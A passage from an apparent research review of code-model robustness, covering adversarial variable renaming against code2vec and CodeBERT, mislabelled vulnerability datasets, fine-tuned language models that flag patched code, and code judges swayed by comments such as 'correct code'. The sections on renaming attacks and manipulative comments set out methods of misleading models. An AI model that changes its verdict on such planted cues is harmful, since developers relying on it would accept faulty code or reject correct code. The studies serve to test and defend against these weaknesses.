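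Srikant and colleagues report that random edits had no effect on their network, whether they made one edit or five, and conclude that an edit has to be well chosen to do damage. A result of exactly zero across 2,800 functions is hard to reconcile with the code2vec results, even allowing for the different network and language. This discrepancy is a reason not to assume that one model's random-edit figure applies to another.

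Even a search finds only the worst result its algorithm can find, so a low error rate may mean that the network is robust or that the search was weak. On the same Python functions, an earlier method that picked a random location and then optimised the new text made 19.87% of the words wrong with one edit, while the best method from Srikant and colleagues made 30.25% wrong.

### Whether renamed code is a fair test

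It seems odd to blame a network for relying on variable names, because programmers choose names to tell other programmers what the code does. A person asked to name a method would also treat a variable called `array` as evidence. This objection is strongest for naming and summarising, where the correct answer is itself a matter of human convention. Srikant and colleagues make a similar concession about print statements, which they say probably affect the meaning of the summarising task. When they disallowed print statements, one edit still made 26% of the words wrong. The objection is much weaker for tasks like finding overflows, because a variable's name doesn't affect whether a write is out of bounds.

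Variable names carry useful information, but code2vec seems to have relied on them more than it needed to. When Yefet and colleagues hid all variable names from the trained network, its F1 fell to 80 on methods that it had previously named perfectly. They then trained a new version without variable names, which was immune to renaming and reached an F1 of 90 on the same methods. The drop from 100 to 90 probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by training without names, because the new version may have been right about some methods that the original got wrong.

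The complaint that no programmer would write such code, with variables named `scsqbhj`, is easier to test. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) argues that people may reject code with poor names even if machines accept it. Its method, ALERT, uses a pre-trained model to suggest names that fit the surrounding code, then picks those closest in meaning to the original. In one example, changing `buffer` to `queue` misled the model. The targets were versions of CodeBERT and of GraphCodeBERT, a related encoder that also uses data flow.

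Later comparisons suggest that unnatural names explain part of the high success rates. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) found that methods producing less natural code were generally more effective, possibly because such code is unlike anything in the training data. But *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a survey, describes RNNS, which takes its replacement names from real code. RNNS made smaller changes than ALERT and still misled CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 more effectively on six tasks in three programming languages.

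The problem therefore remains when the search is restricted to natural names. But an algorithm picked `queue` because it changed the answer, so these studies cannot show how often that name would cause trouble if a programmer chose it. `queue` is also not quite a synonym for `buffer`, so it might mislead a human reader too, though a reader could check it against the rest of the code.

### Encoders in 2026

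Language models have taken over much of the work on code, and names can mislead them too. Encoders are still used because they are small and cheap to run. For example, they remove duplicates from training data and flag near-identical code written by agents. In *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (August 2026), He, Xu and colleagues tested four encoders: CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and two versions of ContraBERT, whose training already includes altered copies of programs.

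One task was clone detection, which here means finding other programs that solve the same problem. The score is highest when all the matching programs come at the top of the list. The other task was classification, in which the model has to identify the problem that a program solves. The researchers rewrote the test programs with up to six edits at once. They replaced every variable name with a random string, converted loops from one type to the other, spelled out increments such as `x++`, and reversed `if` statements. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the four encoders, in percent:

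| Task | Programs | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | Java250 | 77.3–83.5 | 49.6–53.8 |
| Clone detection | Python800 | 83.7–86.1 | 62.2–66.0 |
| Clone detection | C++1400 | 56.2–59.2 | 25.6–30.3 |
| Clone detection | POJ104 (C/C++) | 84.1–90.8 | 56.0–64.2 |
| Classification | Java250 | 97.8–98.2 | 65.8–68.6 |
| Classification | Python800 | 98.9–99.1 | 63.3–78.6 |
| Classification | C++1400 | 89.5–89.7 | 39.9–41.5 |
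| Classification | POJ104 (C/C++) | 98.5–98.7 | 50.4–52.0 |

Encoders that had classified more than 98% of the POJ104 programs correctly were right on only half of the rewritten ones, even though no algorithm had searched for harmful edits. CodeSage did no better, although it has 1.3 billion parameters and the others have about 125 million. Its clone detection score on Java250 fell from 72.4 to 25.9.

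The rewriting was far heavier than everyday variation, since few programmers would replace every name with random characters and convert their loops at the same time. The flip rates for `var0` come from a much milder change, so the two sets of results can't be used to judge whether encoders are more or less fragile than code2vec. The edits were also made all at once, so it is unclear how much of the loss is due to renaming.

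He and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of a point or less between encoders mean little, but drops of 20 to 50 points are still meaningful. The programs are solutions to competitive-programming problems and may not represent industrial code. The rewriting tools can also change a program's behaviour in rare cases, such as when Python's `+=` operates on a list, and the researchers have not measured how often this happened. They propose further pretraining on rewritten programs as a remedy, which recovered a median of 30% of the lost performance in clone detection and 9% in classification.

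## Vulnerability detectors that confuse a bug with its fix

The overflow detectors often kept flagging programs after the fault was removed, but those programs came from a deletion procedure, and some did not look like code a programmer would write. Developers create a more natural version of this test each time they fix a vulnerability. The fixed function usually keeps its name, layout and purpose, and may differ from the faulty one by a single condition. A detector that responds to the fault should flag the old version and pass the new one.

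By the time researchers ran this test on language models, they already had other reasons to distrust the detectors' scores.

### Scores on code from real projects

*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested four detectors with published accuracies of up to 95% on functions from real projects. Their performance fell by about 73% on average. Retraining the detectors on real code still left their performance about 54% below the published results.

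Some of the functions came from an existing collection and the rest from a new one, ReVeal, which covers Debian's Linux kernel and Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. The researchers looked for patches that developers had marked as security fixes. They labelled the old version of each function that a patch changed "vulnerable". They labelled the new version "clean", along with any functions the patch left unchanged. About 9% of the 18,169 functions were vulnerable.

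VulDeePecker, a recurrent network, had a published precision of 86.9%. On real code its precision was 11.12%, and retraining raised it only to 17.68%. Part of this decline is expected because precision drops when vulnerable samples are rarer, and they made up about 31% of VulDeePecker's own data but 9% of ReVeal. That difference alone would have lowered precision only to about 60% if the detector had kept its recall and false alarm rate.

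The older datasets were part of the problem. Most had copies of the same samples in the training and test data, 68% in the worst case. Chakraborty and colleagues also used explanation techniques to show that the detectors relied on many parts of the code that had nothing to do with vulnerabilities, such as particular variable and function names.

*Toward Improved Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detection* (2024) reports that ReVeal's creators could not supply the patches behind much of their data because of an error during collection. Other researchers therefore cannot easily check the labels for that data.

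Larger models did no better on stricter data. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset with more careful labels. According to *Learning to Focus* (2025), it was the largest collection of real C and C++ vulnerabilities at the time, with 175,797 functions for training alone. A language model with seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul, an older and very popular dataset, but only 3.09% on PrimeVul. In the strictest settings, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about as well as random guessing.

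### A classifier that only counted words

If detectors can score well on BigVul and fail on PrimeVul, perhaps BigVul rewards something other than finding vulnerabilities. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, tested this with a classifier that could not follow what a program does, because its only input was how often each word occurred in a function. The classifier used gradient boosting, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it.

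Word counts leave out the order of the code. Suppose `buf` has ten cells and `n` is never negative:

```c
if (n > 9) return;  buf[n] = 'x';
buf[n] = 'x';  if (n > 9) return;
```

The first line is safe because it checks `n` before writing, but the second checks it only afterward. Both lines contain exactly the same words, so the classifier would have to give them the same label.

The table shows its F1 next to that of the best published detector for each dataset. For comparison, the last column shows the F1 of a detector that flags every function. Such a detector has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share *s* of vulnerable functions, so its F1 is 2*s* / (1 + *s*). This column assumes that the test data has the same share of vulnerable functions as the whole dataset. All values in the table are percentages.

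| Dataset | Labelled vulnerable | Word counts | Best detector | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5 | 86 | 96 | 9 |
| Devign | 47.9 | 62 | 68 | 65 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4 | 11 | 48 | 10 |

On BigVul, the word-count classifier came within about ten points of the best detector, and training and testing it on a laptop took half an hour. On Devign, flagging everything as vulnerable would give a slightly higher F1 than the classifier's, and the best detector is barely above that level. The word counts still carry some information about Devign's labels, because the classifier's accuracy was 63%, while always answering "secure" would give 52%. On DiverseVul, the word counts were almost useless.

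Risse and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment shows only that a detector could score well on BigVul without finding vulnerabilities, not that published detectors do so. They summarise more direct evidence from an earlier paper by Risse and Böhme. Tests on code changed without altering its meaning showed that detectors had overfitted to features unrelated to the label. Training on changed code helped only against the specific changes in the training data. The detectors were barely better than chance at telling a vulnerable function from its patched version.

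### What a single function can show

Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers from leading conferences and journals and found that 88% treated vulnerability detection as a yes-or-no question about one function. They object that the function alone often doesn't provide enough information to answer it.

Two security researchers on the team studied 300 functions labeled "vulnerable", 100 each from BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. They spent more than 150 hours reading the patches and any public vulnerability reports. Only 39 of the BigVul functions, 47 of the Devign functions and 65 of the DiverseVul functions were the source of a vulnerability. Many of the wrong labels arose because all three datasets apply the label to every function that a security patch changes. For example, if a developer fixes an overflow by passing the buffer's size to a function, every caller has to change too, so every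 caller is labeled vulnerable.

The two researchers then concluded that no one could recognise any of the 151 real vulnerabilities from the function alone. For example, one function from Google's TensorFlow Lite divides by `num_splits` and crashes if `num_splits` is zero, but whether it can be zero depends on the code that calls the function. For 82 of 90 functions labelled "secure", the researchers could also invent a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable.

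The dataset labels a function by whether it made its own program vulnerable, which is a demanding standard. A function that divides without checking the divisor may be labeled safe because every current caller passes a safe number, even though a reviewer could reasonably ask for a check. When the label depends on code the detector never receives, the detector can match it only by guessing or by using a shortcut.

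Pairs of bugs and fixes reduce this problem without removing it. Consider a small function before and after a repair:

```c
void put(char *buf, unsigned n) { buf[n] = 'x'; }
void put(char *buf, unsigned n) { if (n < 10) buf[n] = 'x'; }
```

Nobody can be sure that either version is safe without knowing the size of `buf`, but the second is safer because its code includes a check that the first lacks. A detector that responds to the missing check should flag the first version more readily than the second.

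A paired test needs both recall on the faulty versions and the false alarm rate, which here is the share of patched versions that the detector still flags. F1 alone can mislead, because a detector that flags every function gets an F1 of 67% when the test has equal numbers of faulty and patched functions.

### Five language models and the patches they flagged

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, ran paired tests on language models that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, to find vulnerabilities. They merged PrimeVul, DiverseVul and a third collection into 436,489 C and C++ functions, from which they made two datasets:

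- V2P ("vulnerable to patched") has 24,747 vulnerable functions and 19,418 patched versions.
- V2N ("vulnerable to normal") has the same vulnerable functions and 19,418 unrelated functions with no known vulnerability.

The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The researchers trained each model on either dataset, in one version to return only a verdict and in the other to write out its reasoning first. A much larger language model wrote the sample explanations. It received the correct label, the type of weakness and the developer's description of the change, so it did not have to find the answer itself.

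Without written reasoning, models had F1 scores of 78 to 84% when trained and tested on V2N, and 59 to 68% when trained and tested on V2P. Judging by the published rates, about 57% of the V2P test functions appear to be vulnerable, so flagging every function would give an F1 of about 73%. All five models scored below that on V2P, even though they had trained on pairs.

Huang and colleagues then tested the models trained on V2N against patched code. This is the situation of a developer who buys a detector on the strength of an ordinary benchmark and runs it on repaired functions. The table shows the percentage of vulnerable and patched functions that each model flagged:

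| Model | Vulnerable, no reasoning | Patched, no reasoning | Vulnerable, with reasoning | Patched, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5 | 94.4 | 63.4 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 97.8 | 94.4 | 64.2 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 94.4 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 96.9 | 95.2 | 46.3 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 97.4 | 94.8 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

The models without reasoning flagged nearly everything as vulnerable. Huang and colleagues call this failure the "Semantic Trap". The models learn to recognize the kind of code that tends to be vulnerable, but not to tell whether the vulnerability is there.

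They also conclude that written reasoning greatly reduces false alarms but makes models miss more vulnerabilities. The false alarm rate fell by 30 points or more, but recall fell almost as much. With reasoning, the models flagged vulnerable functions 3 to 6 points more often than patched ones, compared with 2 to 3 points without it. Most of the drop in false alarms therefore came from flagging less code overall, and only a little from better telling a bug from its fix.

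The 94% figure may be too high. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B flagged 84% of the vulnerable functions in the V2N test set but 97% of those in the V2P test set, although both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions. So the two test sets probably held different subsets of them. If so, some functions in the V2P test set may have been in the V2N training data, and a model that had learned to label them vulnerable would tend to flag their near-identical patches too.

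The models trained and tested on V2P avoid this problem because both versions of a function are on the same side of the train-test split. Without reasoning, these models flagged 57 to 78% of vulnerable functions and 46 to 68% of patched ones. Each model flagged vulnerable functions 5 to 11 percentage points more often than patched ones, a difference far too small for practical use.

Wrong labels lower the best achievable score. Risse and colleagues found that only about two-thirds of the functions labeled vulnerable in DiverseVul really are, so a perfect detector would mark the rest as safe and be scored as missing them. But it would not flag patched code, so these labeling errors can't explain why the models flagged so much of it. Missing context is a better explanation, since a model that isn't given a patched function's callers may still classify the function as unsafe.

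### Small edits and small fixes

Huang and colleagues also changed the test functions in seven ways that preserved their meaning. They gave parameters or the function itself a random name, and added comments, spaces, line breaks, code that can never run, or an unused function. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 percentage points for the models without reasoning, but mostly by about one point or less for the models with reasoning.

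These losses are modest compared with the results on patched code. They may understate how often individual answers changed, because a wrong answer that becomes right cancels out a right answer that becomes wrong. They also combine slight edits, such as an extra space, with more noticeable ones, such as a new function name. The models with reasoning started with lower scores, so their scores had less room to fall.

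Another experiment tested whether the models were better at telling the two versions in a pair apart when the patch had changed more of the code. The researchers retrained the models on complete pairs and measured the similarity of each pair with CodeBLEU, a score that compares wording, syntax and data flow. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, F1 rose from 50% on the most similar pairs to 63% on the least similar. The other models showed the same pattern.

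For single functions, however, the connection is very weak. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 meaning no tendency either way, was between about −0.03 and −0.07 for the five models without reasoning. These values are statistically significant only because there were thousands of test functions. Small fixes are also harder for anyone to notice, as Huang and colleagues point out, so the correlation is poor evidence of a shortcut.

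With reasoning, the correlation was too weak to distinguish from zero. These models may no longer have relied on the amount of changed text, but Huang and colleagues say the result could also be a floor effect, in which scores are so low throughout that they have little room to vary. F1 was around 50% or less for most of these models at every level of similarity.

The researchers had another language model sort the faulty explanations by cause. In one test of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 32% of the false alarms involved a mistake about which code runs and in what order, and 18% involved invented behaviour of library functions. Among missed vulnerabilities, the shares were 6% and 5%. These figures are rough because they depend on one language model's classification of another's explanations.

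All five models are small by current standards. Huang and colleagues doubt that size alone would solve the problem, but they did not test larger models.

### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

A correct verdict can also come with a wrong explanation. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, give an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. The function prepares a network address for display, and the relevant lines, with their arguments left out, are these:

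```c
char addr_text[MAXPATHLEN];
strncpy(addr_text, ...);
sprintf(addr, ...);
```

The vulnerability is in the `strncpy` call, which copies text into `addr_text` and can read past the end of the source. `strncpy` takes a limit on the number of characters, and programmers often choose it over functions without one. But a limit that fits the destination can be larger than the source. If the source also lacks the zero that marks the end of a text in C, the call keeps reading into the memory after it.

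Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly returned "vulnerable", but its explanation named the `sprintf` call as the main problem, because `sprintf` writes text without checking that it fits. It called the use of `strncpy` a partial safeguard and "good practice". An ordinary test would count this answer as a success, even though a developer who followed its advice would replace `sprintf` and leave the actual vulnerability in place.

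To measure how often this happens, Lu and colleagues tested ten other models. Six were standard language models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. The test used 114 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and their patches, for a total of 228 samples. Each sample came with related code, including callers up to three levels away, type definitions and global variables, so missing context is less likely to explain a wrong answer.

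GPT-5 summarised the cause of each vulnerability from the patch, the public report and the developers' discussions, and human experts verified all 114 summaries. Each of the ten models received every sample twice, once with a basic request and once with a request that named the type of weakness to look for. GPT-5 then judged whether the cause in each answer matched the verified one.

Of the 4,560 verdicts, 2,394 were correct, but 725 of those (30.3%) came with wrong reasoning. This share was 34.6% with the basic request and 26.1% when the request named the type of weakness. Grok-4 was among the strongest models, yet with the basic request it gave 128 correct verdicts out of 228, 39 of them with wrong reasoning.

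The verdicts were also poor. Overall accuracy was 52.5%, and because half the samples were vulnerable and half were patched, always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. Some of the correct verdicts with wrong explanations may have been lucky guesses.

GPT-5's judgements were fairly reliable. Two of the researchers checked 400 of them by hand and found that GPT-5 was wrong in 9% of the mismatches it reported and 1.5% of the matches. If these error rates also hold for the correct verdicts, the true share of those with wrong reasoning would be about 29%. A harder problem is that real functions can have more than one flaw, and an answer that describes a genuine vulnerability other than the known one counts as a mismatch.

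Lu and colleagues also examined the pairs and found that even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly about both the vulnerable and the patched version in fewer than 30% of cases, which is a poor result in itself. The researchers infer that a model which has correctly identified a vulnerability fails to understand the patch more than 70% of the time. This does not follow, because the remaining pairs include those where the model failed on the vulnerable version.

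### Explanations after the code was rewritten

The researchers tested whether correct explanations stay correct when a program is changed in ways that preserve its meaning. They sampled 100 programs from Juliet, a collection of artificial programs, and removed comments and names that gave away the answer. They then made changes such as renaming variables and adding code that has no effect, but kept the lines that caused the vulnerability the same. They confirmed that every program compiled, and two of the researchers checked that its meaning had not changed.

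Their measure is a stricter F1, which counts a vulnerability as found only if the explanation names the right cause. The table gives this reasoning F1 in percent, before and after the rewriting:

| Model | Basic request | Weakness named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 → 14 | 5 → 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41 → 19 | 44 → 23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 → 9 | 20 → 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50 → 12 | 67 → 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 → 12 | 69 → 44 |
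| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40 → 24 | 51 → 58 |
| QwQ-32B | 89 → 72 | 89 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75 → 58 | 87 → 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 → 23 | 96 → 80 |
| Grok-4 | 69 → 24 | 93 → 73 |

The average loss was 26.7 percentage points with the basic request and 14.5 when the request named the weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 lost about 46 points with the basic request but far less when the weakness was named. Perhaps the added code gave them more to flag, and naming the weakness kept them from reporting something else. Claude Sonnet 4 improved in one setting, apparently because its answers identified the inserted code as irrelevant.

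The paper's description does not make clear whether the original programs still had their revealing comments and names when the models were tested on them. If they did, removing those hints would account for part of the loss, and the rewriting itself would have a smaller effect.

### Training a model to justify each step

Lu and colleagues tried to improve the explanations with a training method called DAGVul. The model must write its reasoning as numbered steps and state which earlier steps each one depends on. For an overflow in a loop, the result might look like this:

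1. Fact from the code: `buf` has ten cells.
2. Fact from the code: the loop counts `n` from 0 to 10.
3. From steps 1 and 2: `buf[n]` can write to cell 10, which does not exist.
4. From step 3: the code is vulnerable.

The model first learns from 8,157 examples in this format. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it produces many answers and training favours those that earn rewards. An answer earns one reward if its steps all lead to a verdict, and another if the final step agrees with the known cause.

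The researchers tested DAGVul on 114 samples from the SVEN dataset, after removing those that shared a source with the training data. It improved reasoning F1 by an average of 13.3% over the alternatives they tried, mainly through better precision. With the basic prompt, Qwen3-8B reasoning step by step found 44 of 57 vulnerabilities for the right reason before DAGVul training, but raised 33 false alarms. After training, it found only 33, with 3 false alarms. This trade-off suits a team overwhelmed by warnings, but not one for which missing a vulnerability is unacceptable.

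Lu and colleagues also report that a small Llama model with DAGVul training was competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the request named the weakness, scoring 78.9% against Claude's 76.1%. Both models found 43 of the 57 vulnerabilities, but the small model raised 9 false alarms and Claude raised 13. With the basic request, Claude's best result was higher than that of either DAGVul-trained model.

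Agents scored highest with the basic request. Claude Code and Codex, which can search a project's files for context, reached a reasoning F1 of 78.5% and 81.4%, compared with 74.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This test was exploratory and used different samples from those given to the ten models, so we can't use the scores to measure how much the newer systems have improved. But the scores are consistent with the objection that a function alone often doesn't contain enough information to tell whether it is vulnerable. An agent may also be able to run the program and trigger the fault, which is stronger evidence than a written explanation.

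## Fault finders and code judges swayed by names and comments

Vulnerability detectors often have to classify a function without seeing the code that calls it. Fault localisation and code judging largely avoid this difficulty because the model receives a whole program and a description of what it should do. In fault localisation, the model has to name the line that contains a mistake, and in code judging, it has to decide whether the program does what the description asks. Adding a comment or renaming a variable doesn't change the correct answer in either task, but language models have often changed their answers after such edits.

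### Finding the same fault twice

In April 2025, researchers released a large fault-localisation experiment, which they later extended to newer models. It uses more than 1,300 Java and Python programs, and each test has four steps:

1. Take a program with a written specification and insert one fault. This can be a swapped operator, a number that is off by one, a wrong true-or-false condition or a misplaced `return`.
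2. Give the model the program and its specification, and ask for the number of the faulty line.
3. If the answer is right, edit the program without changing its behaviour, and keep track of where the faulty line ends up.
4. Give the edited program to the same model, with no record of its first answer, and ask again.

The researchers excluded programs whose specifications were too vague to determine where the fault was. They then added dead code, which can never run, added misleading comments, or gave variables misleading names, such as `index` for a count. In Java programs, they also changed the order of the functions. The model under test wrote the dead code, comments and names. Unlike in the attacks on code2vec, no algorithm searched for the most harmful ones.

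The ten models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4, Qwen2.5-Coder and QwQ. The experiment had 750,013 tasks. After the edits, the models missed 78% of the faults they had found before.

One of the programs simulates a self-driving car. Its fault is the `- 1` in the line that updates the car's vertical position:

```python
self.rect.y += self.change_y - 1
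```

The researchers added a function for debugging sensor values in a place the program could never reach. The model then flagged a logging call inside that function as the fault.

Dead code impaired the models more than misleading names or comments did. They found 20% of the faults again after dead code was added, compared with 26% after misleading comments and 29% after misleading variable names. Changing the order of functions in Java programs reduced accuracy by 83%. When an edit was repeated, the share of faults found again fell slowly, from 43% after one edit to 29% after eight in Python, and from 16% to 9% in Java.

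Most of the loss therefore came with the first edit, and very different edits led to similar losses. This could mean that the models' answers were fragile in general, but it could also mean that part of the loss had nothing to do with the edits. Many of the first answers may have been lucky. GPT-4o found only 20 to 33% of the Python faults in the unedited programs, depending on the type of fault. If a model had a 30% chance of finding any given fault on each attempt, its second attempt at the *same* program would miss 70% of the faults it found on the first. The real loss from run-to-run variation would be smaller, because faults differ in difficulty and a model that finds an easy one will usually find it again. But the 78% includes any such loss, and subtracting it would require a second attempt at the unedited programs.

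### Newer models on short programs

Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, obtained a very different result with newer models. They inserted 610 faults into 144 Python solutions to problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. One solution calculates the best profit from buying at one price and selling at a later one. In the faulty version, the second line adds the lowest price so far, `mi`, when it should subtract it:

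```python
for v in prices:
    ans = max(ans, v + mi)
    mi = min(mi, v)
```

The researchers rewrote each faulty program in five ways, producing 3,022 usable programs. The first method changed all variable names to single letters, the second split statements and replaced numbers with expressions (`7 - 7` for 0), and the third restructured loops and conditions. The fourth added dead code, always-true conditions and generic comments, such as a warning not to modify the code. The fifth combined many of these changes. The researchers kept a rewritten program only if its fault-free version passed every test, the faulty version failed in the same way as before, and correcting the tracked faulty line repaired it.

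Two of the models, Sol 6.1 and Luna 6, are from OpenAI. The third, Qwen 3.8, has 27 billion parameters and ran on the researchers' own server. The table gives the percentage of faults that each model found. In the last two columns, the model could also run the program, either if it chose to or with an instruction to gather evidence that way:

| Model | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten, running optional | Rewritten, running encouraged |
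|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Renaming, split statements and dead code each lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. Restructured loops and conditions lowered it more, and the combined rewriting lowered Luna 6's accuracy by 3.8 points. In about 70% of the new errors by Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 on restructured programs, the model blamed a double negative that the rewriting had introduced into a condition. The mistake is understandable, because some of the inserted faults were an extra or missing "not", and the models were told that there was exactly one bug. Running the program shows that the double negative is harmless, and accuracy recovered almost completely when the models could run it.

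Daxerer and colleagues suggest three reasons why the earlier losses were so much larger. The 2025 experiment counted only faults that the model had already found, and most of its models were older. Its programs were also longer, averaging 250 lines, while the faulty LeetCode programs had a median length of about 13 lines.

The edits also differed. A single-letter name gives no information about a variable, whereas `index` for a count gives false information. The grading was probably more generous too. When the rewriting had split a faulty statement across several lines, Daxerer and colleagues accepted any of them. When they accepted only the exact line, Luna 6's score on rewritten programs fell from 96.7% to 89.4%. LeetCode solutions are also public, so the models may have seen many of the correct versions in training. For these reasons, we can't use the two experiments to calculate how much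 models have improved. But the newer one shows that three current models can find nearly every simple fault in a short, well-specified program, whatever its variables are called.

### Six surface features and the verdict on a program

A judge model must decide the broader question of whether code has any fault at all. Developers use such judges when they have no tests to run, for instance to choose among programs written by another model. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the verdict depends on features unrelated to correctness.

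They collected solutions that people had submitted to beginners' programming contests in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language, they took 200 problems with one correct and one incorrect solution each, and removed all comments. They then made one of six changes:

- a comment that reads "correct code"
- a comment that attributes the program to an expert
- a comment that attributes it to a beginner
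- two or three comments that describe the program's task wrongly
- random names of 24 letters for all variables
- an extra function that the program never uses

The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each received the description of the problem and the program, and had to write out its reasoning before the verdict. The table gives the percentage of Python programs that three of the judges accepted as correct. For a perfect judge, every "right" column would contain only 100 and every "wrong" column only 0:

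| Change | GPT-4o, right programs | GPT-4o, wrong programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, right | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong | Gemini 2.0 Flash, right | Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 36.9 | 64.2 | 19.3 | 79.7 | 36.5 |
| "Correct code" | 92.2 | 49.0 | 82.8 | 34.7 | 88.1 | 48.2 |
| Expert author | 84.6 | 39.2 | 63.2 | 18.7 | 81.3 | 39.8 |
| Beginner author | 79.6 | 29.0 | 53.2 | 13.2 | 76.0 | 32.2 |
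| Wrong description | 60.5 | 17.5 | 48.7 | 14.5 | 68.8 | 23.5 |
| Random names | 87.3 | 44.6 | 73.0 | 31.0 | 84.3 | 48.2 |
| Unused function | 77.7 | 32.8 | 60.7 | 19.8 | 81.6 | 43.2 |

The comment "correct code" made every judge accept more programs, both correct and incorrect, in every language. For correct programs, the increase ranged from 5 points for GPT-4o to 35 for the smaller Llama. Wrong descriptions made all six judges reject more correct programs, by 10 to 31 points. A beginner's comment usually lowered acceptance, and random names usually raised it. The expert's comment had little effect on most judges, and a single unused function raised acceptance in some cases and lowered it in others.

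Moon and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4o's accuracy fell by as much as 26.7 percentage points. This drop was on correct Java programs whose comments described them wrongly, of which GPT-4o accepted 59.8% instead of 86.5%. But it also rejected more of the incorrect programs, 78.5% instead of 63.3%, so accuracy over both groups together fell only from about 75% to 69%. The comments mainly made the judge less likely to accept any program, and had a smaller effect on how well it told correct programs from incorrect ones. A team that relied on this judge would still lose far more good code, though it would also let through less bad code.

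The random names are the most puzzling case. Moon and colleagues varied the length of these names in Python programs judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash. One-letter names made the judge stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, increasingly so as they got longer. They suggest that the judge may treat long names as a sign of sophistication.

Adding more unused functions had a clearer effect. With eight of them, the same judge accepted 89% of the correct programs, up from 80%, and 53% of the incorrect ones, up from 37%. The additions also made the programs more than five times as long, and Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity.

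### Larger judges and imaginary tests

Larger models were not reliably steadier. Wrong descriptions shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 20.8 points up or down, compared with 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini. For Llama, the averages were 19.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and 11.7 for the 8-billion one. However, the smaller judges' accuracy had less room to fall. The small Llama accepted only 12% of correct Python programs to begin with, so a comment could hardly make it reject many more. The comment "correct code", which pushes judges towards accepting a program, moved the small Llama by 28.7 points and the large one by 24.7. These results are a good reason not to assume that larger models are steadier, but only weak evidence that they are less steady.

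Verdicts shifted even though all the judges wrote out their reasoning. In examples where a claim of correctness or expertise changed the verdict, the reasoning was sound but the judge still reached the wrong conclusion. When given a wrong description, the judge repeated the false information to justify rejecting a correct program.

Moon and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases and work through the Python programs with them before judging the programs. This helped against wrong descriptions, which reduced acceptance of correct programs by 3.3 points instead of 10.8. It did little against the comment "correct code", which still raised acceptance by 8.1 points, compared with 8.4 before. It also lowered the judge's accuracy on unedited programs from 71.6% to 66.8%. The model only worked out in text what the programs would do with its test cases. Running the programs would have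 produced outputs that no comment could influence, although the model could still have expected the wrong output for a test case.

The wording of the request also affects code judges' decisions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked judges to choose the better of two pieces of code, and changed only the request around them. Cues that favoured the better piece raised accuracy, and cues that favoured the worse one lowered it. Distracting material in the request caused the largest shift for a GPT-based judge, reducing its accuracy at judging test code from 77.46% to 62.51%. One general-purpose Qwen judge answered in the required format only about 44% of the time. Zhao and colleagues recommend swapping the order of the two pieces and reporting how much such changes affect the result.

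Automated code review faces the same problem, because it often uses a fixed prompt that asks for a verdict, an explanation and a correction. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that leading instructions can manipulate these judgements and that judges may favour code that resembles their own output.

### Neutral and deceptive edits

None of the edits in these experiments change what the program does, but some are misleading. A neutral edit, such as reordering functions or renaming a variable to a single letter, adds no false information. A deceptive edit does, such as a comment that describes a different task or a variable name that suggests the wrong role.

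The objection that people rely on variable names too applies equally to comments. Take a program with no specification except this:

```python
# return the highest price
return min(prices)
```

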